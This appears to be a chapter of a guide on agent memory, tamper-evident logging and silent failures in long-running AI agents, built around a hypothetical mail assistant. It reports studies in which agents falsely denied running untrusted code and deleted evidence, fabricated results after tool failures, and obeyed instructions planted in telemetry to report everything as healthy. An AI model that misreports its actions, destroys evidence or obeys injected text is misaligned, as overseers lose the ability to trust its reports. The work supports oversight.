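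*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a run in which researchers planted ten facts. The last summary contained none of them, while a store that the harness injected into the context delivered all ten. This was only one run, but it illustrates the same difference between having a fact on disk and getting it to the model.

### Keeping the procedure outside the window

The same approach works for the state of a task. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that stores an agent's position in its work outside the context window. A file called a runbook defines phases, such as planning, execution and review, and the conditions for moving between them. For each run, the runtime records the current phase, earlier transitions and unmet checks. After a restart or a compaction, the agent queries this record instead of reconstructing its position from a long transcript.

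In the longest run that Qin and colleagues describe, an agent spent 22 hours improving a runbook for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its context was refreshed or compacted during the run, but the record remained available throughout. When the agent tried to stop early, a hook (a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point) could return the unmet obligations and prompt it to continue. The run slowed down, which Qin and colleagues attribute to terminal output piling up in the interface.

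This evidence comes from one run, reported by the people who built StateM, and there was no matching run without it. The run shows that such a record can last 22 hours, but not that the agent would have lost its place otherwise or that the method would work for weeks. Qin and colleagues also note that StateM can restore the phase it recorded, but can't recover work that nobody saved or undo a sent email. Some of its checks run a command and examine the result, while others only ask the agent to confirm that it has done something, which is a self-report even when it appears in a structured field.

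Stored procedures can also be wrong. In two of the Terminal-Bench tasks, several answers satisfied the instructions, but the scoring program accepted only one. Repeated feedback could lead the agent to save the accepted answer as though the task required it. Qin and colleagues conclude that experience needs to be filtered before it is stored as memory.

### How a wrong note becomes evidence

The mail assistant can go wrong within a single night, but an agent's behaviour can also change over months, even if its model stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) attributes this slower change to how the agent's memory is compressed, retrieved, revised and maintained.

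At 01:30 the agent reads a message from a client named Rao: "I can probably do Thursday at 3, but I need to check with my partner." It saves the note "Meeting with Rao, Thursday 15:00," which omits that Rao hasn't confirmed the time.

At 02:00 another client, Okafor, asks for a meeting on Thursday at 3. The model's input now contains the note but not Rao's message. The assistant replies that its owner is busy, offers Friday, and saves a second note: "Offered Okafor Friday because of the Rao meeting."

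At 07:00 a new call to the model writes the morning report. It receives two notes that mention a meeting with Rao and reports the meeting as confirmed. Both notes depend on the same misread sentence, so the second only appears to corroborate the first.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an existing error affects an agent's behaviour, from reproduction, in which the agent writes the error's influence back into memory. The paper is about rules that agents infer from experience, but the distinction fits here. The reply to Okafor is propagation, and the second note is reproduction.

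If Rao later cancels, the assistant may correct the first note but never reopen Thursday for Okafor. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) identifies this gap in current memory systems. One of the better systems can mark a changed deadline as out of date, but it doesn't re-evaluate the meetings that depended on it.

Tests of real memory systems suggest that such errors are common. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what personal agents saved when a user never responded to a proposal made in conversation. The agents recorded 86–100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. One agent, Hermes, also kept outdated values in 27–47% of cases after the user had revised them. Another experiment, summarised in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested whether memory systems preserve a source's limits on how a claim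 may be used. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept the claim but lost the limits. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

An agent doesn't reliably correct its notes when it sees evidence against them. *KEEPER* (2026) traces an agent's memory in a simulated household. According to that memory, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot held an unknown substance, but the agent was actually in the kitchen and the pot was empty. After an observation that contradicted both claims, the agent corrected its recorded location but kept the claim about the pot. The recorded location later became wrong again, and the claim about the pot eventually dropped out of memory without being corrected. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) finds that an outdated memory can still influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one.

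*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how much it helps to keep the original material by altering stored records and tracing them through to the agent's answers. About 80% of the altered records were still in memory at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The alterations raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The test used one mid-sized open model, so the numbers may not transfer to others. The results still support having the mail assistant store the source message's identifier and exact wording with every note, and reopen the message before acting on the note.

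### Eight months of one agent's memory

A memory system can also break while everyone still trusts it. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) reports on eight months of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a research codebase that grew to about 633,000 lines. From January 2026, Helwig and the agent treated the work as one continuous effort. They carried it across compactions and sessions with an index file that the agent read first, append-only records, and a set of standing rules. They added a searchable memory in May and began recording the memory system's own operation on 2 July. In the last two months, the agent had to resume from saved material at 90 session boundaries.

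Early in Helwig's project, the agent proposed in three consecutive sessions to build a subsystem that already existed, even though the relevant design documents were in its context each time. The system therefore keeps a list of past decisions and dead ends, and a filter adds an entry to the context only when it seems relevant to the current prompt. The system captured 154 possible decisions and 186 possible dead ends, but only 59 of the decisions and 47 of the dead ends passed review.

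At the start of each session, a health gate runs eleven checks and prints one line, which either confirms that all passed or names the fault and its fix. The checks compare file ages with a limit, confirm that every expected hook has run, and send a test request to the local semantic search server. If that request fails, the gate identifies whether the server is down, the model is missing or the model is still loading, because each needs a different fix. Each check compares a measured value with a fixed threshold or an expected result, and no language model judges the outcome.

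Between 2 July and 30 August the system recorded 78,933 hook runs and 85 failures, about one in 930:

| Cause | Failures | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoding on Windows | 20 | Fixed |
| Database search faults and locks | 34 | Fixed |
| Output sent to a program that had already exited | 13 | Fixed |
| Duplicate entries from simultaneous saves | 4 | Stopped for no known reason |
| Control characters in saved text | 14 | Fixed |

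All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks, and none came in the last 20 days. Four duplicates stopped by themselves, which Helwig attributes to luck. Those 20 days without failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ten of them had only about a sixth of the usual activity.

Helwig doesn't describe any of the 85 failures as silent, but the count would miss any failure that wasn't recorded. The paper lists the known gaps: a hook could crash before writing its record, the store of records could fail, or something could break mid-session and go unflagged until the next gate.

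Ten days of detailed monitoring recorded no hook failures but exposed another kind of fault. The system's backup model for searches produced vectors of 768 numbers, but the index required 1,024, so the backup could never have worked. Whenever the main model failed, the backup only added about 18 seconds of loading time, and in the worst case the notes for one prompt arrived too late to use. The gate now checks the backup model's vector size in advance.

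The human and the agent who operated the system also wrote the record. Claude built much of the system, ran its daily reviews, traced its own hook failures, derived every number in the paper and helped draft the text. Ordinary code logged each hook run, which makes the failure counts more trustworthy than notes from memory. The judgements about which injected notes were relevant are less reliable, because Helwig's side made them without an independent rater. Outsiders can't recompute the figures because the underlying data is private.

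Helwig acknowledges other limits. The study covered one project with one operator and had no comparison period without the memory system, so newer models and a more practised operator may account for some of the improvement. Nobody measured how much time or how many tokens the system used. Helwig has registered a plan for two further tests, each lasting 14 days. One will switch off the injected notes to see whether the agent proposes existing work again, and the other will switch off the health gate to see whether faults go unnoticed for longer.

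## What to record, and who should write the record

Helwig could count 85 hook failures in two months because ordinary code had logged every hook run. The mail assistant's owner needs the same kind of log to check the sentence about 40 messages and 5 replies. It must show which replies were sent and which only may have been.

### One entry, field by field

At 03:00 the assistant tries to send a reply to a client, and the request times out. The harness should record the attempt like this:

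| Field | Entry for the 03:00 reply |
|---|---|
| Cycle | Cycle 9 of the night |
| Entry and parent | Entry 9.5, inside entry 9.0 (the cycle as a whole) |
| Time | 03:00:21 to 03:00:51, from the harness's clock |
| Model | The version the harness requested and the version that answered |
| Tool | send_reply |
| Arguments | Recipient, identifier of the message it answers, text of the reply |
| Result | None |
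| Error and original cause | Timeout: the mail server accepted the connection but did not respond within 30 seconds |
| Cost | None for this call (the model calls have their own entries) |
| External effect | Unknown |

The harness must timestamp each log entry, because the model has no clock. Computer clocks can jump when they synchronise, so each entry also needs a sequence number to preserve the order.

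The model field needs two values, the model requested and the model that responded, because a provider can answer a request for "gpt-4" with a specific dated version, and the harness may have switched to a fallback model. If the assistant starts answering clients differently, the owner can then check whether the model changed at the same time.

Software often replaces an error with a vaguer one as it passes the error along. The 03:00 cycle ended early because the model provider refused a later call under its rate limit. If the entry contained only "cycle failed", the owner might blame the mail server, so the harness should keep the first error message along with any later ones.

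The result is what the harness received, and the external effect is what changed in the mail system. The effect can be confirmed (with the identifier the server gave the message), absent because the server rejected the request, or unknown. The harness should write one entry before each call and another when the call ends. If it crashes in between, the unmatched first entry shows that a reply may have gone out.

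*Observability*, a page in a practitioners' wiki on agents, adds permission decisions, approvals, the reason a run stopped and when compaction took place. Knowing when compaction took place would help an owner investigate an unapproved deletion, since the summary may have dropped the rule against deleting without approval.

### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

Engineers call the record of one operation a *span*. It has a name, a start, an end and the identifier of the operation that contains it. A *trace* is a set of spans that share one trace identifier, and software can draw it as a tree. This is the trace of the 03:00 cycle:

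```
invoke_agent mail-assistant       stopped by rate limit
├── execute_tool list_new_mail    2 new messages
├── chat                          model asks to open one
├── execute_tool open_message     text returned
├── chat                          model asks to send a reply
├── execute_tool send_reply       timed out, effect unknown
└── chat                          provider refuses: rate limit
```

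The tree of spans can continue across agents. In an example from Sentry's *AI agent observability*, one agent hands its work to another through a tool call, and the second agent's spans appear beneath that call. This works only if the first agent's harness passes on the trace identifier. Otherwise the log shows the two agents' work as unconnected.

The operation names in the tree come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for operations and fields, which let monitoring products read spans from unfamiliar software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identity and version, the requested and responding models, the error type and the number of tokens. A harness can add other fields, such as the cycle number and the external effect.

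These conventions are in use but unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had "Development" status, with no official release, as of 21 August. Field names have changed between versions. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the version history compiled by the database company Greptime (2026). A dashboard that looks only for the old name would show no activity, even though the agent was working normally. An agent that runs for months should therefore store the conventions' version with its spans.

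Vendors are already adding support ahead of a stable release. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write the code that produces the spans, a program called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the code. The human review matters because the conventions govern names and formats, so a span can follow all of them and still record a timed-out reply as sent.

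### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the model writes the log, the log is another self-report. If the harness writes the log to a disk that the agent can write to, the agent may delete the log while freeing up space or overwrite it.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an outside record can add. The researchers gave agents a routine data-processing task in a workspace that contained an untrusted file. If the file's code ran during the task, it left a harmless marker on the disk. Across 90 trials with 15 models, the researchers logged every command, and a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change.

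The untrusted code ran in 62 trials. Only 13 of the agents' final reports in those trials mentioned the security issue, and three of the 13 denied that the code had run. The outside records for those three trials showed 2, 6 and 19 executions.

In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent expressed some awareness of the risk at some point, so many of the omissions weren't due to ignorance. The agents' instructions were about processing data, which may explain why some reports left the matter out but doesn't explain the denials.

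Inspecting the disk afterwards would not have settled the question either. Agents deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four, once with a summary of the task. In another trial the code never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been.

Each model had only six trials, all with the same simple harness, and some agents may have noticed they were being tested. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often agents leave such things out, but much stronger evidence for using an outside monitor, because without one the researchers could not have confidently identified the false denials.

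For the mail assistant, the harness should run under an account that the agent's tools cannot use and send each log entry to a store that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The mail server's delivery log is better evidence of what was sent than anything the harness writes, because the server may have accepted a reply whose confirmation never reached the harness. The Sent folder is less reliable, since an assistant that can delete mail can delete messages there too.

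### Detecting later edits

An administrator or an intruder might still be able to change the stored log. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a different value, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same value. The harness computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

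h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. If someone changes entry 5 from "timed out" to "accepted", anyone who recomputes the chain will get a different h(5) and a different value for every later entry. Removing or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

The person who changed entry 5 could also recompute and save all the later hashes. The harness therefore has to copy the latest hash somewhere they can't reach, such as the owner's phone, after every cycle. The copy also reveals deletions from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid but no longer includes the hash on the phone. Entries written since the last copy aren't protected.

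A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. If a bug wrongly records the 03:00 reply as accepted, the chain protects that entry like any other. It also can't reveal an event the harness never logged, because the numbering continues without a gap.

### When there is nothing in the log

Suppose a count of new messages for 04:30 comes to zero. There may have been no new mail, but the count would also be zero if the harness was down or if the mail server had rejected an expired token. The log needs a different mark for each case:

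| Mark | What happened at 04:30 | What the owner can conclude about the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing new | The query succeeded and returned no messages | No new messages were in the mailbox |
| Not recorded | The harness was not running | Nothing |
| Access refused | The server rejected the query | Nothing, until someone renews the token |

The harness must write an entry even for a cycle that finds no work, so that readers can distinguish an idle cycle from a missing one. It can't write "not recorded" while it is down, so separate software has to add that mark later by comparing the schedule with the entries. Some diagnostic tools return an empty result when the operating system denies them access, which makes these refusals easy to miss.

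He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, built a system that attaches a statement of coverage to every answer. The software that produces the records numbers them, groups them into batches, signs each batch and links it to the one before by a hash. A collector checks the batches and periodically stores the latest hash in a separate place. When someone queries a period, a verifier checks the signatures, the links and the numbering, and compares the end of the log with the separately stored hash. It then returns one of four marks:

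- *complete*, if every check succeeds
- *gap*, if record numbers are missing
- *truncated*, if the log stops short of the stored hash
- *tampered*, if the contents fail verification

In He and Yu's scheme, an empty answer marked "complete" means that the trusted recording software observed and accepted no matching event. They do not claim that no such event took place, because parts of the system may have had no recording software. They also assume that the software producing the records is honest and that its signing keys are safe. Their scheme has no mark for refused access, so the recorder would have to log each refusal as an event.

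They tested the system on two simulated online services, a hotel-booking site and a shop, and deliberately caused faults in both. In 60 queries, an agent had to determine whether a particular component had failed. The component was healthy each time, but a neighbouring one had a fault. The verifier correctly certified in all 60 that the healthy component had not failed. Agents that used conventional telemetry wrongly blamed it 26.7% of the time.

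He and Yu then interrupted the network in 30 trials. The verifier reported a gap in 28 and a truncated log in the other two, and never reported the record as complete. It also caught all 500 deliberate alterations to stored records. Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so this result mainly shows that the software implements them correctly.

The telemetry in these tests described the services, not the agents' actions, and the language models were from 2024. The four marks would work just as well for an agent's log, but a newer model might make fewer wrong accusations even without them.

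### The mail assistant's night

The harness's entries for the night can be summarized in one line per cycle. "New" counts the messages that arrived since the previous cycle, and "opened" counts how many of those the assistant fetched in full.

| Start | Cycle | New | Opened | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | Completed | 6 | 5 | 1 accepted |
| 23:30 | Completed | 4 | 3 | |
| 00:00 | Completed | 3 | 2 | 1 accepted |
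| 00:30 | Completed | 2 | 2 | |
| 01:00 | Completed | 1 | 1 | |
| 01:30 | Completed | 2 | 2 | |
| 02:00 | Completed | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted |
| 02:30 | Completed | 1 | 0 | |
| 03:00 | Stopped by rate limit | 2 | 1 | 1 timed out, outcome unknown |
| 03:30 | Stopped by rate limit | 1 | 0 | |
| 04:00 | Completed | 1 | 2 | |
| 04:30 | Completed | 0 | 0 | |
| 05:00 | Completed | 2 | 2 | |
| 05:30 | Completed | 3 | 2 | |
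| 06:00 | Completed | 4 | 3 | 1 accepted |
| 06:30 | Completed | 7 | 5 | |
| **Total** | **14 of 16 completed** | **40** | **31** | **4 accepted, 1 unknown** |

At 04:00 only one message was new, but the assistant opened two because it was catching up on mail from the stopped cycles. The harness had given the model only the sender and subject line of the nine messages it never opened. No later entry shows whether the 03:00 reply went out. The owner can use these lines to check each claim in the morning report.

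The completion alarm should also have gone off during the night. The 02:30 cycle finished at about 02:31, and the next completion came some 90 minutes later, so the 43-minute limit ran out at 03:14.

### Storage, privacy and length

The entries take up little space. A record in OpenTelemetry's JSON text format averaged 512 bytes in measurements by He and Yu. At that size, with 48 cycles a day and ten entries per cycle, the mail assistant would produce about 90 MB a year.

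Full model inputs are far larger, because the harness sends the whole context again with every call. With an average context of 100,000 tokens (about 400 KB of text) and three model calls per cycle, storing these inputs would add roughly 21 GB a year. Storing each message once and putting only its hash in the log entries removes most of that.

*Observability* suggests saving money by keeping every error but only 10–20% of successful requests. That may be enough for finding faults in a busy service, but it would make the log unreliable for checking self-reports. If the harness has discarded the entry for a successful reply, the log can't confirm the agent's claim "I sent the reply", and it can't support any claim that the agent didn't take an action. It is safer to keep a record of every action and drop some of the bulky content.

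The log is also a second copy of other people's mail, and different people may be able to read it. OpenTelemetry's current conventions capture message content only if the operator turns this on. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let instrumentation capture content but required an off switch, with privacy as the first reason. The mail assistant's log can hold a message's identifier and hash in place of its text, and anyone with access to the mailbox can then confirm which message the entry refers to. An outsider could still guess a very short message by hashing likely candidates.

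If a client asks the owner to erase an email whose text is inside a chained entry, removing it breaks the chain. Storing the text separately and keeping only its hash in the chain lets the owner delete the text without breaking the chain. He and Yu store long texts this way and remove personal details before signing, because nobody can change a signed record afterwards.

At ten entries per cycle, a month's log has 14,400 entries, which hardly anyone will read. Ordinary code can produce totals like those in the table above, but the full log still has to exist, because any summary that discards information leaves some questions unanswerable. He and Yu prove this by noting that if two different logs produce the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which log it came from. They label every summary with the exact range of records behind it, so that a reader can go back to those records.

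A language model can search a long log, but it may then read text that strangers wrote. The researchers He and Yu planted instructions in telemetry, such as an order to report that everything was healthy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 31 of 50 trials when it read the OpenTelemetry records, and in none of 50 when free text was stored separately from the structured fields. But in 48 of the trials with separate storage, the model never opened the free text, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had to read that text.

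## Failures that raise no alarm

The mail assistant's log shows that two cycles stopped early and leaves it unclear whether one reply was sent. If nobody reads the log and no alert reaches the owner, these are *silent failures*, meaning failures whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. A failure is also silent if the owner receives an alert containing only a code that doesn't help them identify the cause.

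*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) builds on an eight-week study of silent failures in one personal assistant, which runs on OpenClaw and has been in use since March 2026. The assistant's scheduled jobs, about 40 in all, collect papers and notes, analyse them and send the results to the user. The study documented 22 incidents, each with a written postmortem that traces the failure to its cause. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

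Wu designed and operates the system. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build it and write the postmortems, and drafted the paper. Wu and Claude also classified the incidents, and no independent coder checked their choices. The counts therefore describe a single system as its operators saw it, and another system could have a very different mix of incidents. The individual incidents are better evidence, because the postmortems and code are public and readers can trace each failure from cause to effect.

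### Five mechanisms

The study sorts the incidents into five classes by mechanism. The largest, with eight incidents, covers forgotten steps and blind spots in diagnosis. Wu (2026), in *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine*, gives an example. The system's job list showed a new daily analysis job as enabled, but nobody had run the command that adds it to cron. The job missed two runs at 22:30, and the user noticed after 48 hours. There was no error message because a job that never starts writes no log.

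Some failures come from the environment in which a program runs. In one that Wu reported in April, three cron entries lacked a prefix that loads the user's settings, so the jobs ran with a placeholder instead of the owner's phone number. WhatsApp notifications failed for three days without a logged error, while all 692 tests the system had at the time passed.

Design-assumption mismatches occur when one part of the system relies on something that another part doesn't always provide. One program read a model's answer by position, taking the title from one line and the next field from the line after it. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and the user received messages with a separator string as the title. Tests often miss such faults because they are built on the same mistaken assumption. In another incident, 12 tests passed on headings in a format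 the live system never produced, while the live system sent three message windows instead of four.

An error message can also lose the cause of a failure before it reaches a person. For two days the evening digest failed with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The system had stopped using its main model provider after repeated errors, and the daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider's reply explained the failure, but one program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next ignored the body of that error, and a third kept only the code and its standard phrase. Wu also scanned the system's shell scripts and found 51 calls that sent notifications but discarded any error message.

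The remaining class is fabrication, in which the system turns an error into false content and delivers it to the user.

### The platform crisis

Every night, one job went through about 290 notes. A series of model calls extracted points of interest, and a final call combined them into an analysis for the user. One night the following happened:

1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character.
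2. The program that was writing a request to the model hit an error on that character and stopped partway, which left the request incomplete.
3. The service that received the request rejected it with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote this error message to standard output, the channel from which the calling program read the model's results.
5. The calling program saved the error messages as if they were points extracted from the notes.
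6. The final call asked a model to find connections in this material. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. From the fourth step onwards, software could not detect any failure, because each program received text and passed text on. The decisive part of the repair was a single redirection in a shell script, which sent the log messages to standard error, a separate channel that programs use for diagnostics.

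Wu calls this *fail-plausible* failure, in which a system turns an internal error into coherent, appropriate-looking and false output. The idea extends an older one, *gray failure*, which Huang and colleagues described in 2017. As *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) explains, a gray failure is a partial failure that some components can detect and others can't. A server with a faulty processor core may pass every health check while its applications run extremely slowly, so the monitoring software has no sign of the fault. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the user received a punctual, well-written digest, which seemed to be evidence that the job had worked.

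In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked about software architecture 36 minutes later, the model instead gave instructions for granting a scheduling program full disk access. Weeks later, an unrelated investigation found that missing disk access was causing trouble elsewhere, but the model had no evidence of that when it answered, so its advice was still ungrounded.

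A script can produce a false report without a model. When the model call in a weekly review failed, a fallback script collected some leftover headings, presented them as the review, and recorded that a model had written the text. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### How often agents build on bad data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often a fault leads to a fabrication by introducing planned tool failures into 2,100 runs with four agents. The agents used real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers knew the right answer to each task. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with an agent asserting a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. A collection of incidents can't show this rate, because it omits the faults that caused no trouble.

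How often agents fabricated an answer depended more on the type of fault than on the model. They did so in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data without an error, and in 15.3% when the operating system refused access. In most of the other runs where access was refused, they reported that the data was unavailable. One truncated file contained half the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, although the full table came to $48,750.

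Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned, to separate the effect of the response's content from that of the fault type. Misleading partial data led to fabrications in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit refusal. For the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was small (37% compared with 33%). An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication after refusals but not after partial data, probably because an agent that hasn't detected the missing data doesn't identify its own values as invented.

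Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up single values, such as an account balance, with tools that never returned a usable answer. Under a typical operator's prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported "ok" and returned a redacted value. Dishonest answers included unsupported values and false excuses for not answering.

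Truncated results caused the most fabrication in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, but very little (3.5%) in those by Sethi and colleagues. The two experiments cut the data differently. Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value, so the gap was obvious, whereas half a sales table can still look complete. Their remedy is a sentence requiring the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answers. It cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%, but it can only help if the retrieved data contains some sign of trouble, so it is probably less effective when truncation is hard to notice.

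According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), 11 of 15 public research services returned no error for at least one plausible mistake. Some ignored a misspelt filter, and others cut a page of results short. Most agents still gave a number when a warning was attached to the suspect result. Wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer. Only enforcement by the harness worked reliably across models.

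For the mail assistant, the harness could enforce this by comparing the number of messages the server returns with the mailbox's unread count. If the server returns 20 messages and the unread count is 27, the harness fetches the other seven before it calls the model, or marks the cycle as incomplete. The model then can't mistake one page of messages for the whole mailbox.

### When silence looked normal

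The assistant in Wu's study once went 13 hours without answering its user. After handling an alert, it wrote a note that the task was complete and saved it as HEARTBEAT.md, apparently choosing the name as it would for any scratch file. But OpenClaw reserves that name. If the file contains text, the framework prompts the model to reply with a fixed code for "nothing to report" when nothing needs attention.

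From then on, the model answered every user message with that code, and OpenClaw discarded these answers just as it discards replies from uneventful wake-ups. The model, the file system and the message filter all worked as designed. The fix stops the model's file tools from writing to reserved files, so an attempt leaves only a harmless placeholder.

The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing with a permission error, and the investigators tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format, its ownership settings and a loose connection. During that time, the tools for listing open files and snapshots often returned nothing, which the diagnosis software recorded as "normal/empty".

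The operating system's log finally showed that macOS had blocked the backups, because it denies full disk access to programs started by cron unless the owner grants it. It had also blocked the diagnostic tools, so their empty output was not evidence about the disk. The tools now record error messages separately from results and mark refusals explicitly, as the mail assistant's log does.

### Who noticed

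A user found about 70% of the failures by noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks (automatic comparisons of the system with its operators' rules) kept passing through most of the incidents. The operators then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, without writing any code.

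Tests found close to none of the failures, partly because of how the study chose its cases. It collected only silent incidents, so it left out any fault that a test caught before release. The tests may have stopped hundreds of such faults. The result shows that passing tests don't rule out silent failure, but it isn't a measure of how useful the tests are overall.

The 70% figure is more informative because it compares ways of finding failures that the tests had missed. It may still be too high for other systems, because this user was also the developer and paid unusually close attention. An owner who skims the morning briefing would not notice that a digest was shallow. The shares are also rough estimates.

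Tests that pass can be misleading in other settings too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, a term it uses only for security flaws in work that had passed its unit tests.

The study also omits failures that nobody had found by the time it ended, so 60 days is the longest delay only among the failures that had been found. In September 2026, the operators discovered that two jobs had been saving notes without their content for about five months. The jobs called the note-writing program with options it didn't recognise. The program threw away the content, saved the name of the first option as the entire note, printed "recorded" and reported success. It did this 327 times, and the notes went into the search index and the nightly analysis. The fault probably began while the study was still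 counting incidents.

### Making failures visible

The easiest remedy is for programs to write results to one channel and log messages to another. The receiving program should also check that its input has the expected form before passing it to a model. In the mail assistant, for example, an error from the mail server belongs in the log's error field. If the harness put it in the text of a message, the model might summarise it for the owner as news from a client.

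Text that belongs in the model's input needs a label showing its origin. The assistant in the study now rates each source on a five-level credibility scale and removes automatic alerts from the chat history before the model receives it. After the operators added labels and stricter instructions to one job, phrasings they associated with fabrication fell by 53–92%. This before-and-after comparison only counted wording, so it doesn't show whether the analyses became more accurate, or whether the labels or the instructions caused the drop.

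Forgotten steps can be found by comparing what should exist with what does. Wu's program compares the list of enabled jobs with cron's actual schedule and reports any job that appears only in the list. For the first week it could only send alerts, and it found the same 36 jobs in both places. The operators then let it create missing cron entries, at first in a dry run that displayed each change without making it. Some differences must be resolved by a person. The same program found seven model providers in the configuration but only two in operation, because the other five had no access keys, which no program could supply.

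Automatic repair also caused problems. A mismatch in how the program compared entries led it to add a duplicate to the schedule, and the duplicate came back three times. The operators returned the audit to dry runs and ruled that an audit may observe the system but not change it. The mail assistant's monitor can follow the same rule by reporting, but not rerunning, the two cycles that stopped early.

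Alarms must travel by a route that still works when the system they monitor fails. When the assistant's message gateway went down, three alarms should have gone off. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program logged a warning without sending it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was working. Alerts about the gateway now go out by a separate route. If the mail assistant can't send mail, its owner should get a text message or phone notification, since an email from the same account wouldn't arrive.

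Operators can't trust any of these guards until somebody has seen it raise an alarm. The system once had 67 governance checks that passed for months while running empty code, because the operators had put the code in one field of a configuration file and the program read another. They found out when they tested a new check by deliberately breaking the rule it was meant to enforce, and it still passed. In this practice, called sabotage testing, the tester introduces a fault, confirms that the right alarm goes off and reaches a person, then removes the fault and confirms that the system returns to normal.

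On a test copy of the mail assistant, the owner could replace the model provider's key with an invalid one just after a cycle completes. The completion alarm should reach the owner's phone 43 minutes after that cycle finished. In a second test, with an expired mail token, the log should show "access refused" and not zero new messages. Each test covers every step from the fault to the owner, while a test of the alarm's code alone would not.

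### What audits and observers can catch

Partway through the study, the operators reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether their regular audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. They found that the audit could have given a partial warning in two cases but could not have prevented any of the failures. They judged that the checks they had added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure from recurring in 13 of the 15 cases.

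Selection also affects the zero, because an audit that could fully catch a fault would normally have done so, leaving no incident to review. The reasons for the misses are more useful. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check covered the relevant aspect of the system, so running the same checks more often or more carefully would not have helped. Finding new kinds of failure takes other methods, such as having a person read the output or a reviewer look for faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

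An automatic check can stop a known failure from returning if it covers the whole system and not only the place where the failure occurred. The operators fixed one missing import statement by hand, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. When they instead wrote a scan of all the code for a failure, that failure did not recur before the study ended, although some of the scans had been running for only a few weeks.

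In the follow-up, Wu tried to replace the person who reads the output with an automated observer. It checks the assistant's texts every day with five fixed rules, such as a search for error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a language model reviews the text and must quote its evidence word for word. Ordinary code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text. This requirement followed an early error in which the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of a document and wrongly reported the document as truncated because the sample ended mid-word.

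In an offline test, the fixed rules caught all six known fabrications, raised no alarm on four sound texts and missed all four fabrications of a new kind. The rules came from the six known incidents, so they were expected to catch those. Of the 24 incidents in the enlarged collection, 16 left no sign in the output that even the most capable reader could have found.

The observer then ran for 12 recorded days with the power to send alerts, and it sent none. Wu had committed in advance to reporting precision as undefined in that case, because there would be no alerts to score. Nobody can tell from those days whether there was nothing to catch or the observer missed something.

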